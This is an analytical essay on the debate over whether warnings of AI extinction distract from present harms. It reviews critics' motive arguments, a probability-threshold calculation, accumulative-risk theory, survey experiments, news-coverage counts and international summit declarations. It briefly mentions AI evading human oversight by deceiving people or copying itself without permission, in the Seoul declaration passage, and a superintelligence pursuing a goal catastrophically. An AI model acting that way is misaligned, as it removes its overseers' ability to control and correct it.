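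A more radical criticism is that the people who rank the dangers have no right to do it for everyone. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that what counts as the "worst case" depends on culture, because cultures differ in what they mean by intelligence. They offer a less spectacular worst case, in which rich countries and companies write the rules for AI and poorer countries have to live under them. They say this would cause two injustices. "Cultural imposition" means forcing foreign values and rules on people, as colonial governments did. "Hermeneutical injustice", a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, means that a group's experience is left out of the shared understanding because the group has too little influence on it. They quote the example of a chatbot with a female persona that brings foreign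 expectations of women into African communities.

Gwagwa and Mollema's point about culture is doubtful when applied to extinction, which would be as bad for a village in Malawi as for San Francisco, however each place defines "intelligence". It is more persuasive about how to rank less extreme harms and which remedies to choose. It also applies to much of the work on present harms, since a European law against biased algorithms can be as foreign to Malawi as a treaty on superintelligence, and Gwagwa and Mollema object to exported regulation of every kind.

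Concern for poorer countries can also be a reason to take extinction risk seriously. If a few companies in rich countries are taking even a small risk with everyone's life, people in Malawi bear that risk with no say in it and little prospect of sharing the profits. Surveys asking people in poorer countries to rank AI's dangers would help, since both sides currently speak for them.

### What companies gain

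Calo suggests two motives for the companies' warnings. The first is cost, since fixing biased systems or compensating workers takes staff and money, whereas he expects "mitigating" extinction to amount to vague papers, workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories. The second is advertising, since a product that could end the human race must be powerful. Customers will then fear being left behind without it, and American politicians will fear being left behind by China.

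To prove that the warnings are a strategy, critics need to show that companies gain from them and issue them for that reason. *Nature*'s editors pointed to investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, when it reached $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. They also note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. If fear reliably sold AI, we would expect every company to use it, but Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, criticised the preoccupation with speculative dangers. So did Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. This is fairly good evidence against a strategy shared by the whole industry, but a few leading companies could still have one.

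Critics repeated the charge in 2025 and 2026, mostly as an accusation about motive. Bender and Hanna published the book *The AI Con* in 2025. BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reported the theory that apocalyptic talk distracts people from the damage companies already do, and the companies' reply that they are only giving a warning. Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She and Hanna had written something very similar three years earlier.

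Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, also compares AI with tobacco, but draws the opposite conclusion from Swoboda's team. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to ask for more research rather than directly attack the evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have the same aim but a new method: flooding the public with possible future risks. An internal record of an AI company making a similar decision would settle the question better than any argument about who benefits.

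Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) offers something closer to such evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's training and failures, included an alarming story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have since repeated. According to the magazine, OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behaviour. OpenAI didn't have to publish the document, and the magazine suggests that it made its product sound frightening because this was excellent advertising. The criticism of the omission is fair, but the motive is less certain, because a company that hid an alarming result would face a worse accusation later.

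In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport departs further than most from the argument that talk of extinction hides present harms. He accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and wants them to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits and justify the costs. He objects that companies can build useful AI without moving towards catastrophe, so they have chosen to risk the danger they warn about. This objection would be serious even if the warnings did not distract anyone from present harms.

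Companies have no way to answer some versions of the charge about their motives. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in September that almost anything they say sounds suspicious. If they promise that today's AI will change people's lives, many people see hype because of their own experience with it, and if they warn about tomorrow's AI, people ask why they are racing to build it. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes this and advises readers to see such announcements only as a way to "manufacture public trust". A critic who reads an offer to slow down as marketing, and would read silence as concealment, can't learn anything from what companies say. Their actions are more informative, because a warning that costs a company money,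 or binds it to rules it can't later drop, is harder to explain as advertising.

In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive replied that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, as quoted by the AI blogger Willison (2026). He was admitting to a lack of benefits, but the critics had complained about harm.

### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

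Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. They accused the journal of failing to consider how much harm the world would suffer if it was wrong to dismiss existential risk. Price developed the point in his 2024 paper, "Big bang, low bar". He meant the title as a slogan for his rule that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities.

He states the rule in words, but it follows from a short calculation. Suppose a precaution costs C, the disaster would cause a loss of L, and the probability of the disaster is p. If the precaution prevents the disaster completely, it saves pL on average, so it is worth taking when pL is greater than C. The threshold is therefore

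p = C / L

If the precaution removes only a fraction f of the risk, the threshold rises to C / (fL). The table uses a loss of eight billion lives, valued at a modest $1 million each.

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Worth taking if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | All | 1 in 800,000 |
| $10 billion | One tenth | 1 in 80,000 |
| $1 trillion | All | 1 in 8,000 |
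| $1 trillion | One tenth | 1 in 800 |

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 830. On these figures, they should support the first three precautions and be almost undecided about the fourth. Someone can therefore think catastrophe very unlikely and still want to spend a lot on preventing it.

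Price's comparison with aviation is about how safe a technology should be before anyone launches it, which is a separate question. His limit of one in ten million is, as he says, very crude. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, while the same chance of an accident that kills 200 people amounts to 0.00002 deaths. To match a single flight by this measure, the risk from AI would have to be 40 million times smaller than his limit. The aviation figure is also a rate per flight, and it isn't clear whether the matching unit for AI is a year, a new model or the whole history of the technology.

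Price's other example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made the seals for its rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while NASA's own engineers put it at about one in 100. Price uses the case to show that people often have to act on rough and disputed probabilities, and that attacks on the motives of those who give warnings are mostly irrelevant unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. Critics of AI companies would say that motives do bear on credibility here, because the heads of these companies carry on building what they warn about, whereas the *Challenger* engineers wanted to stop a launch that their own managers approved. But this doubt doesn't extend to the many academics who share the concern, such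 as Stuart Russell.

The objection about enormous imagined disasters has force because the formula's threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows. Counting a thousand times as many people in future generations would lower the first threshold in the table from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 800 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined stranger who demands your wallet and threatens an enormous disaster if you refuse. Price denies that the probabilities claimed for AI are tiny, and adds that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. The fraction f provides another answer, because nobody has any reason to think that paying the stranger makes the disaster less likely. That makes f zero, so no loss, however large, makes the payment worthwhile.

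By that reasoning, Calo's criticism is strongest where he predicts that work on extinction would consist of vague papers and workshops, which in effect means that f is close to zero. If he is right, the work is a waste of money even if the danger is real. The calculation also covers the distraction hypothesis, because any neglect of present harms is part of C. Many precautions against fraud and bias pass the same test, so Price's rule doesn't settle how a government should divide its money. But it puts a burden of proof on anyone who wants to drop existential risk altogether, as *Nature* seemed to urge in its headline. Price compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so harmful.

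### Attempts to end the dispute

Several writers have argued that work on present harms and work on catastrophe need not compete. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), the doctoral students Brauner and Chan argued that fixing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had made a related point earlier, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). In a passage quoted by Price, they say that technology can show strong "path dependence", meaning that decisions made now may restrict later choices. A country that gives inspectors the right to examine lending software will already have inspectors and legal powers when more dangerous systems appear.

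Path dependence can also do harm. A country that sets up its inspectors to look only for bias may find it hard to redirect them to other problems. The argument therefore shows that early decisions matter for later risks, but a decision that reduces present harms may still do nothing about future ones or make them worse.

Price draws a similar lesson about money, and credits Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher with a related point in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023). Price says that because time and money are limited, people should plan for both kinds of risk together and avoid inefficient specialisation. This uses Calo's premise to argue against his conclusion. The argument works well where both kinds of risk need the same thing, such as a system for reporting accidents, but less well for an expert on engineered viruses, who would gain little from studying loan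 applications.

Some critics make what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. They say that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, and that society already has good reasons to restrain such behaviour, so it needs to spend little on scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study those scenarios to know which kinds of carelessness are dangerous. The advice to reduce frailty is also too vague to follow if "frailty" covers every decision that could lead to disaster.

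The most developed proposal is *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), which distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk would come from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning the planet's resources into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. If existential risk can be accumulative, some of the harms described in *Nature*'s editorial are early stages of the catastrophe that the editors wanted people to stop discussing.

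Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fabricated media have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

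Whether present harms would really build up like this depends mostly on how well societies recover. Suppose AI adds h points of damage to society each year, and society repairs a fraction r of all existing damage. Then

next year's damage = (1 − r) × this year's damage + h

and the total settles at h / r. With 2 new points a year and half of the damage repaired, it settles at 4 points and stays there, however long the harms continue. If the repair rate falls to a tenth, the total heads for 20. Should society collapse at 15 points, it would do so in the twelfth year after the repair rate fell, although AI was doing no more new damage each year than before.

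So present harms, however numerous or long-lasting, can lead to collapse only if they damage society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh assumes that this ability diminishes as the disruptions spread. The assumption is plausible for some harms, such as fabricated news, which could make people ignore instructions in an emergency. It is much less plausible for others, such as unfair loan decisions, and she acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. She doesn't estimate where the point of collapse lies, and she leaves validating the hypothesis to future simulations.

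Her scenario also relies on more than today's harms. Those harms make the damage worse, but a very large new attack starts the collapse. Nobody has yet used AI to black out three continents, and losing nearly 40 percent of jobs would itself be a disaster.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and money. A better test would be whether places with more AI-generated misinformation or more automated infrastructure take longer to recover from smaller emergencies.

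Even if she is right, some of the competition remains. She recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of separate monitors for accumulative risks, more like the regulators who watch for financial crises. A government would have to pay for both. Treating present harms as steps towards catastrophe also has a drawback that critics such as Hanna and Bender would quickly notice. A man arrested because of a faulty face match has a claim to redress whether or not his arrest makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

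## Tests of whether extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms

The simplest test of the distraction hypothesis is to show warnings about extinction to some people but not others, then ask both groups about the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three such experiments with 10,800 participants in all. On most measures, people who had read the warnings rated present harms about as seriously as people who hadn't, or slightly more seriously. On one measure in one experiment, they rated them less seriously. This is good evidence against a large effect on individual opinion. But critics such as Calo also worry about effects on news coverage, budgets and ministers' time, and the evidence on those is much weaker.

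### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited different people for each of three experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

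Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same for every group.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. The researchers later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

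The table shows by how many points the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A P-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so they also calculated P-values adjusted to a stricter standard.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
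|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
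| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, so participants evidently absorbed them. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also rose, although only the first was statistically significant after the adjustment. The exception was the rating of impact in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points and missed the adjusted significance threshold by 0.001.

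Participants in the third experiment rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but rated the impact of the two about equally. This may be another case of people reacting weakly to the size of a disaster. The rating scale may also contribute, since someone who gives mass job loss a 9 can rate anything worse only one point higher.

### How much distraction the results leave room for

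Adjusting for multiple tests reduces the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but the stricter threshold makes it easier to miss a real effect and wrongly report that there is none. The drop of 0.42 would count as strong evidence of distraction if it were the only test. The main reason to doubt it is that the third experiment didn't find it again.

Even so, failing to find an effect is different from showing that there is none. To show that, researchers would decide in advance how small a drop is too small to matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger. An approximate interval can be worked out from the estimate and its P-value. A change of +0.11 with a P-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, and so a 95 percent interval of

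0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about −0.2 to +0.4

The third experiment therefore makes a drop of half a point very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a drop of a fifth of a point, so a modest distraction effect could still exist. For comparison, the same headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

The results of the second and third experiments also differ by more than chance easily explains. Averaging their estimates for impact, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a drop of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.35 to +0.05. This average is approximate because the published P-value for the second experiment is rounded. It also assumes that both experiments measured the same thing, which they may not have. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated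 one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. The control group also rated statements about existential risk, which reminded its members of the subject. If rating many such statements has the same effect as reading the headlines, the effect of the headlines would have been harder to detect in the third experiment.

In the second experiment, people who read headlines about extinction rated present harms as less serious but more likely. The headlines may make a biased lending decision seem minor next to the end of humanity, while also making AI in general seem more dangerous. If someone would otherwise rate a present harm 7 for likelihood and 7 for impact, the two changes would make these ratings 7.36 and 6.58, and their product would fall only from 49 to 48.4. Ratings aren't probabilities, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how people could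 see a harm as less serious without worrying about it less overall.

The choice of control group matters as well. Critics usually object that extinction takes up space that could have gone to fraud or biased decisions, so the relevant comparison is with the group that read about immediate risks, not with people who read nothing about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomes the study, concludes from the chart of all four groups that news of existential risk raised concern about immediate risks at least as much as news of immediate risks did. "Raised" is too strong, given how uncertain most of the increases are. But if reading about present harms hardly changes people's ratings of them, replacing a few such articles with articles about extinction wouldn't change the ratings much either.

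The experiments can't show what happens after months of headlines, since participants answered after reading five. Any survey can also miss distraction, because asking about wrongful arrests reminds people who had stopped thinking about them. Participants never had to choose which harm to read about, vote on or pay for. The researchers did ask people to rank outcomes and gave them a petition on responsible AI development to sign. Both tasks come closer to a choice, but the main analysis uses the three ratings.

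The researchers were more cautious in public than in their paper's title. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

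Arvind Narayanan thinks the hypothesis has failed for institutions too. The blog post quotes him as saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument", and that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He separates individual opinion from the coalitions that lobby governments, and says that since 2023 safety campaigners and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His view carries some weight because he is a prominent sceptic about catastrophe and once accepted the argument. But it is only his impression of American politics, and the post's author has the opposite impression, believing that ethics campaigners have made "safety" a toxic word in Washington. A reader of the post cautions against inferring from Hoes and Gilardi's result that concern about present harms leaves concern about extinction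 intact.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and research organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on existential risk haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. They say this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the risk to their own lives. If they are right, the warnings can't have drawn much public energy away from present harms, though they could still have used up the energy of the campaigners who wrote them.

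### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists had a version of the distraction hypothesis long before the argument about AI. In the 1990s, Elke Weber developed the idea of a "finite pool of worry" to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to this idea, people can worry only so much, so a new worry pushes out an old one. The main early evidence came from the recession of 2008, when concern about climate change fell as people worried about money.

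The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues asked the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a long lockdown. On three of four measures, they rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. They also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

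However, they were posting about it much less. The team collected almost 124 million Twitter posts from the United Kingdom. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of posts in the year before the pandemic and in 0.064 percent from March to August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Weber worked on the study, which casts doubt on her own hypothesis. The researchers suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention but not a finite pool of worry.

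An early poster of the study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports results from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When someone's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to increase too. In the news and on Twitter, more attention to COVID-19 was associated with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but more to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic was directly affecting.

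Hoes and Gilardi's result is less decisive than it looks because their measures are closer to worry than to attention. During the pandemic, worry about climate change held steady while attention to it collapsed. If talk of extinction affected present harms in the same way, we would expect roughly the survey results they found, along with fewer articles and parliamentary questions about biased decisions.

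The pandemic is only loosely comparable, though, and two of the differences should reassure people who worry about distraction. COVID-19 was an immediate threat that displaced a slower one, while critics of extinction talk think a remote and speculative threat displaces harms that are happening now. Also, extinction warnings and reports of biased decisions are both about AI, so a journalist who starts covering one may go on to cover the other, as reporters who covered the virus went on to cover unemployment.

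People's capacity for worry may be limited. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence as mixed and cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflict. Evensen's team thinks climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people in the decade after the recession. Newer concerns, such as deepfakes, may be easier to displace.

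The main rival to Weber's idea is affect generalisation, the theory that worry about one threat spreads to related ones. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* allows for both at once. Its authors studied worries about the environment, the economy, safety, social issues and immigration in 31 European countries from 2012 to 2019, using equations that ecologists developed for species that share a habitat. In a simplified form, with B for worry about biased decisions and E for worry about extinction, the equation would be

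change in B = B × (r − aB + cE)

Here r is how fast the worry grows on its own and a is how strongly it limits itself. Worry about extinction reduces worry about bias if c is negative and increases it if c is positive. Estimating c would require polling people about both harms in the same words every year.

### What newspapers printed

If extinction has taken over attention to AI, news coverage should reflect that. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 into themes. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", made up 37 percent of the headlines. Eleven percent were about mistakes and failures that had already happened, such as one that led a mayor to threaten to sue after ChatGPT claimed he had been jailed for bribery.

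These figures seem to support the critics, but "Impending Danger" includes a headline about Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation" and another saying that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk, which is the sort of story critics want more of. The study also covers only headlines, which are often more dramatic than the articles under them. It ends on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it can't show the statement's effect.

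Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and found that media attention to AI rose tenfold. AI also became more closely associated with dangers, and experts and political leaders became more central to the stories. With growth on that scale, the number of articles about present harms could double even if their share of coverage fell by 80 percent.

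*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the broadest count. It covers English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and uses a language model to identify and sort the harms described. The figures below are shares of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any negative impact of AI. One article can count in several categories.

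| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abuse material and toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These numbers limit how much coverage of societal harm extinction warnings can have displaced. If every article that mentioned existential risk had instead been an extra article about societal harm, the societal share would have risen from about 51 to 58 percent at most, which would be noticeable but wouldn't transform the coverage. There is a stronger case that environmental harm was neglected, since nearly four times as many articles mentioned existential risk, but the count doesn't show that attention to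 existential risk caused the neglect.

A total for almost three years can hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction dominated the front pages, and it counts a lead story the same as a short item inside. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they tried to collect, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. When they checked the language model against 1,060 harms that people had classified, it had put about 15 percent into a plainly wrong category.

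The measured share of news about extinction depends heavily on the choice of categories. The same three researchers, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), sorted articles from six countries by a scheme developed at MIT, which puts extinction together with ordinary failures and limitations of AI systems. That category appeared in 20 percent of American articles. Articles in it tended to be about chatbots with weak safeguards in left-leaning outlets, and about mass harm or the loss of control over civilisation in right-leaning ones. Quoting the 20 percent as the share of news about extinction would therefore greatly exaggerate that share.

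### Searches, grants and laws

Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. Grunewald looked beyond news coverage, comparing policy, internet searches, Twitter followers and funding before and after the spring of 2023, when existential risk suddenly became prominent. The analysis also considers a parallel with environmentalism.

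Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after that spring. But ChatGPT had raised interest in AI generally, so Grunewald tried to isolate the effect of extinction talk by estimating how searches for each topic varied with searches for existential risk, controlling for that general interest. For most of the 14 topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk was higher, searches for copyright and AI ethics were about 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations lower, respectively. Searches for the critic Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, were about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations higher.

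With 14 topics, one or two of these results could be due to chance. If they are real, talk of extinction brought more attention to the people who objected to it than to the subjects they wanted to discuss. Critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it, which fits that reading. Someone may follow Bender for her attacks on extinction talk and never read about data workers.

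Grunewald's method also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search. A Senate hearing that covered both deepfakes and extinction, for example, would increase both kinds of search and hide any competition between them. Grunewald accepts that each piece of evidence is weak on its own.

The Ford Foundation increased its funding for two prominent groups that work on AI's present harms. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. These increases make it implausible that funding for work on present harms had collapsed by August 2023. However, foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings. Two recipients chosen for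 their prominence also can't represent the whole field.

Grunewald's main policy example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks. Its breadth is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings crowd out all other concerns. But an order can mention every harm and still leave officials to decide which to work on first, and President Trump later rescinded this one.

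The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days after the order, is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they weren't dismissing bias, misinformation or job losses, but that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them. That was a reasonable division of labour if those bodies and governments then dealt with these harms.

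Swoboda and colleagues ask whether talk of extinction is what makes legislators focus on future AI, and whether that focus would take attention away from present harms. They judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", which fairly describes the evidence its proponents have offered. But this doesn't rule out that some legislators have delayed work on present harms, such as a bill on deepfakes, to deal with superintelligence.

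## Company and government records of what was postponed and who was held responsible

Readers can check part of the complaint that governments neglect present harms to focus on distant ones against public records, such as ministers' signed declarations, laws with starting dates, and AI companies' published rules for dangerous models. These records are better evidence of what people promised than of what they did, because a government can sign a declaration that mentions bias without making anyone responsible for reducing it.

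Even so, the records don't fit the simplest version of the complaint. By 2026, the declarations from international AI summits no longer mentioned catastrophe or bias. That same year, the European Union postponed part of its AI law, mostly duties concerning present harms.

### Four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at Bletchley Park in England. They first discussed AI already used in housing, employment, health and justice, and called it urgent to address fairness, privacy and bias. They then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, which they defined mainly as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The best models of 2023 fitted that definition, so the signatories weren't placing all of the danger in the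 future.

The countries divided the work unequally. The joint agenda at the end of the text covers only frontier risk, while they welcomed existing bodies' work on harms in daily life. They also gave the developers of the most powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in May 2024, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows. They named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping people outside governments make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

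The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft of the Paris statement, dated three days before the summit opened in February 2025. It contains no thresholds, and in it the participants merely "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The draft uses the word "risks" once, in a sentence about the integrity of information, and mostly concerns access to AI, work, energy and market concentration. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the final statement, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

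The next summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time the United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration, as did China. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

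| Summit | Signatories | Present harms in the text | Catastrophic harms in the text | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Bias, unfairness, loss of privacy, deceptive content | "Catastrophic" misuse or loss of control | Everyone, and frontier developers most of all |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Loss of privacy, environmental cost | Weapons, AI that evades oversight | Developers, with governments helping to set thresholds |
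| Paris, February 2025 (draft) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | False information, inequality, effects on work, energy use | None | Countries, through joint projects |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Energy use, unequal access | None | Countries and companies, voluntarily |

The Delhi declaration contains no talk of catastrophe, but it doesn't mention bias, privacy, fraud or discrimination either. It focuses instead on access to AI, skills and economic growth. Of these texts, only Bletchley's mentions bias, and it is also the only one that uses the word "catastrophic". If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention once it disappeared.

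Four documents can't settle the question, because each host chose its own theme and a text that 87 countries will endorse tends to contain little that any of them dislikes. Many of the poorer countries at Delhi also see lack of access to AI as a grievance in itself, so an official in Dhaka may think the declaration finally deals with the right harm even if a critic in London thinks it ignores harm.

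Other international bodies hardly mentioned extinction in the first place. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) examines all eight documents from the World Health Organization's foresight exercises between 2021 and 2024. Descriptions of AI as superintelligent, existentially dangerous or hugely transformative were rare, and appeared only in introductions, where they helped explain why the exercise was urgent. The rest covered particular uses of AI in health care and problems such as poor data and bias. The WHO used the dramatic descriptions to draw attention to ordinary problems, roughly the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. But a health agency has little reason to discuss runaway AI, so the WHO may not be typical.

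### From safety to security

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The renamed institute continued to work on remote dangers but stopped working on bias.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He added that the government had to consider both current and future risks, including possible danger from the models themselves and not just from people who misuse them.

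The government kept the harms that police officers, spies and soldiers deal with. Fraud and bias are both present harms, so it wasn't choosing harms by when they occur.

Kyle had sounded different ten days before he sent the letter, when he announced the institute's new name. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he also said that the country had to reduce AI's risks in order to enjoy its benefits. His instructions to the institute are better evidence of his priorities than the line about doomsayers, which was meant for allies and investors and, on its own, would suggest that he had dismissed the danger.

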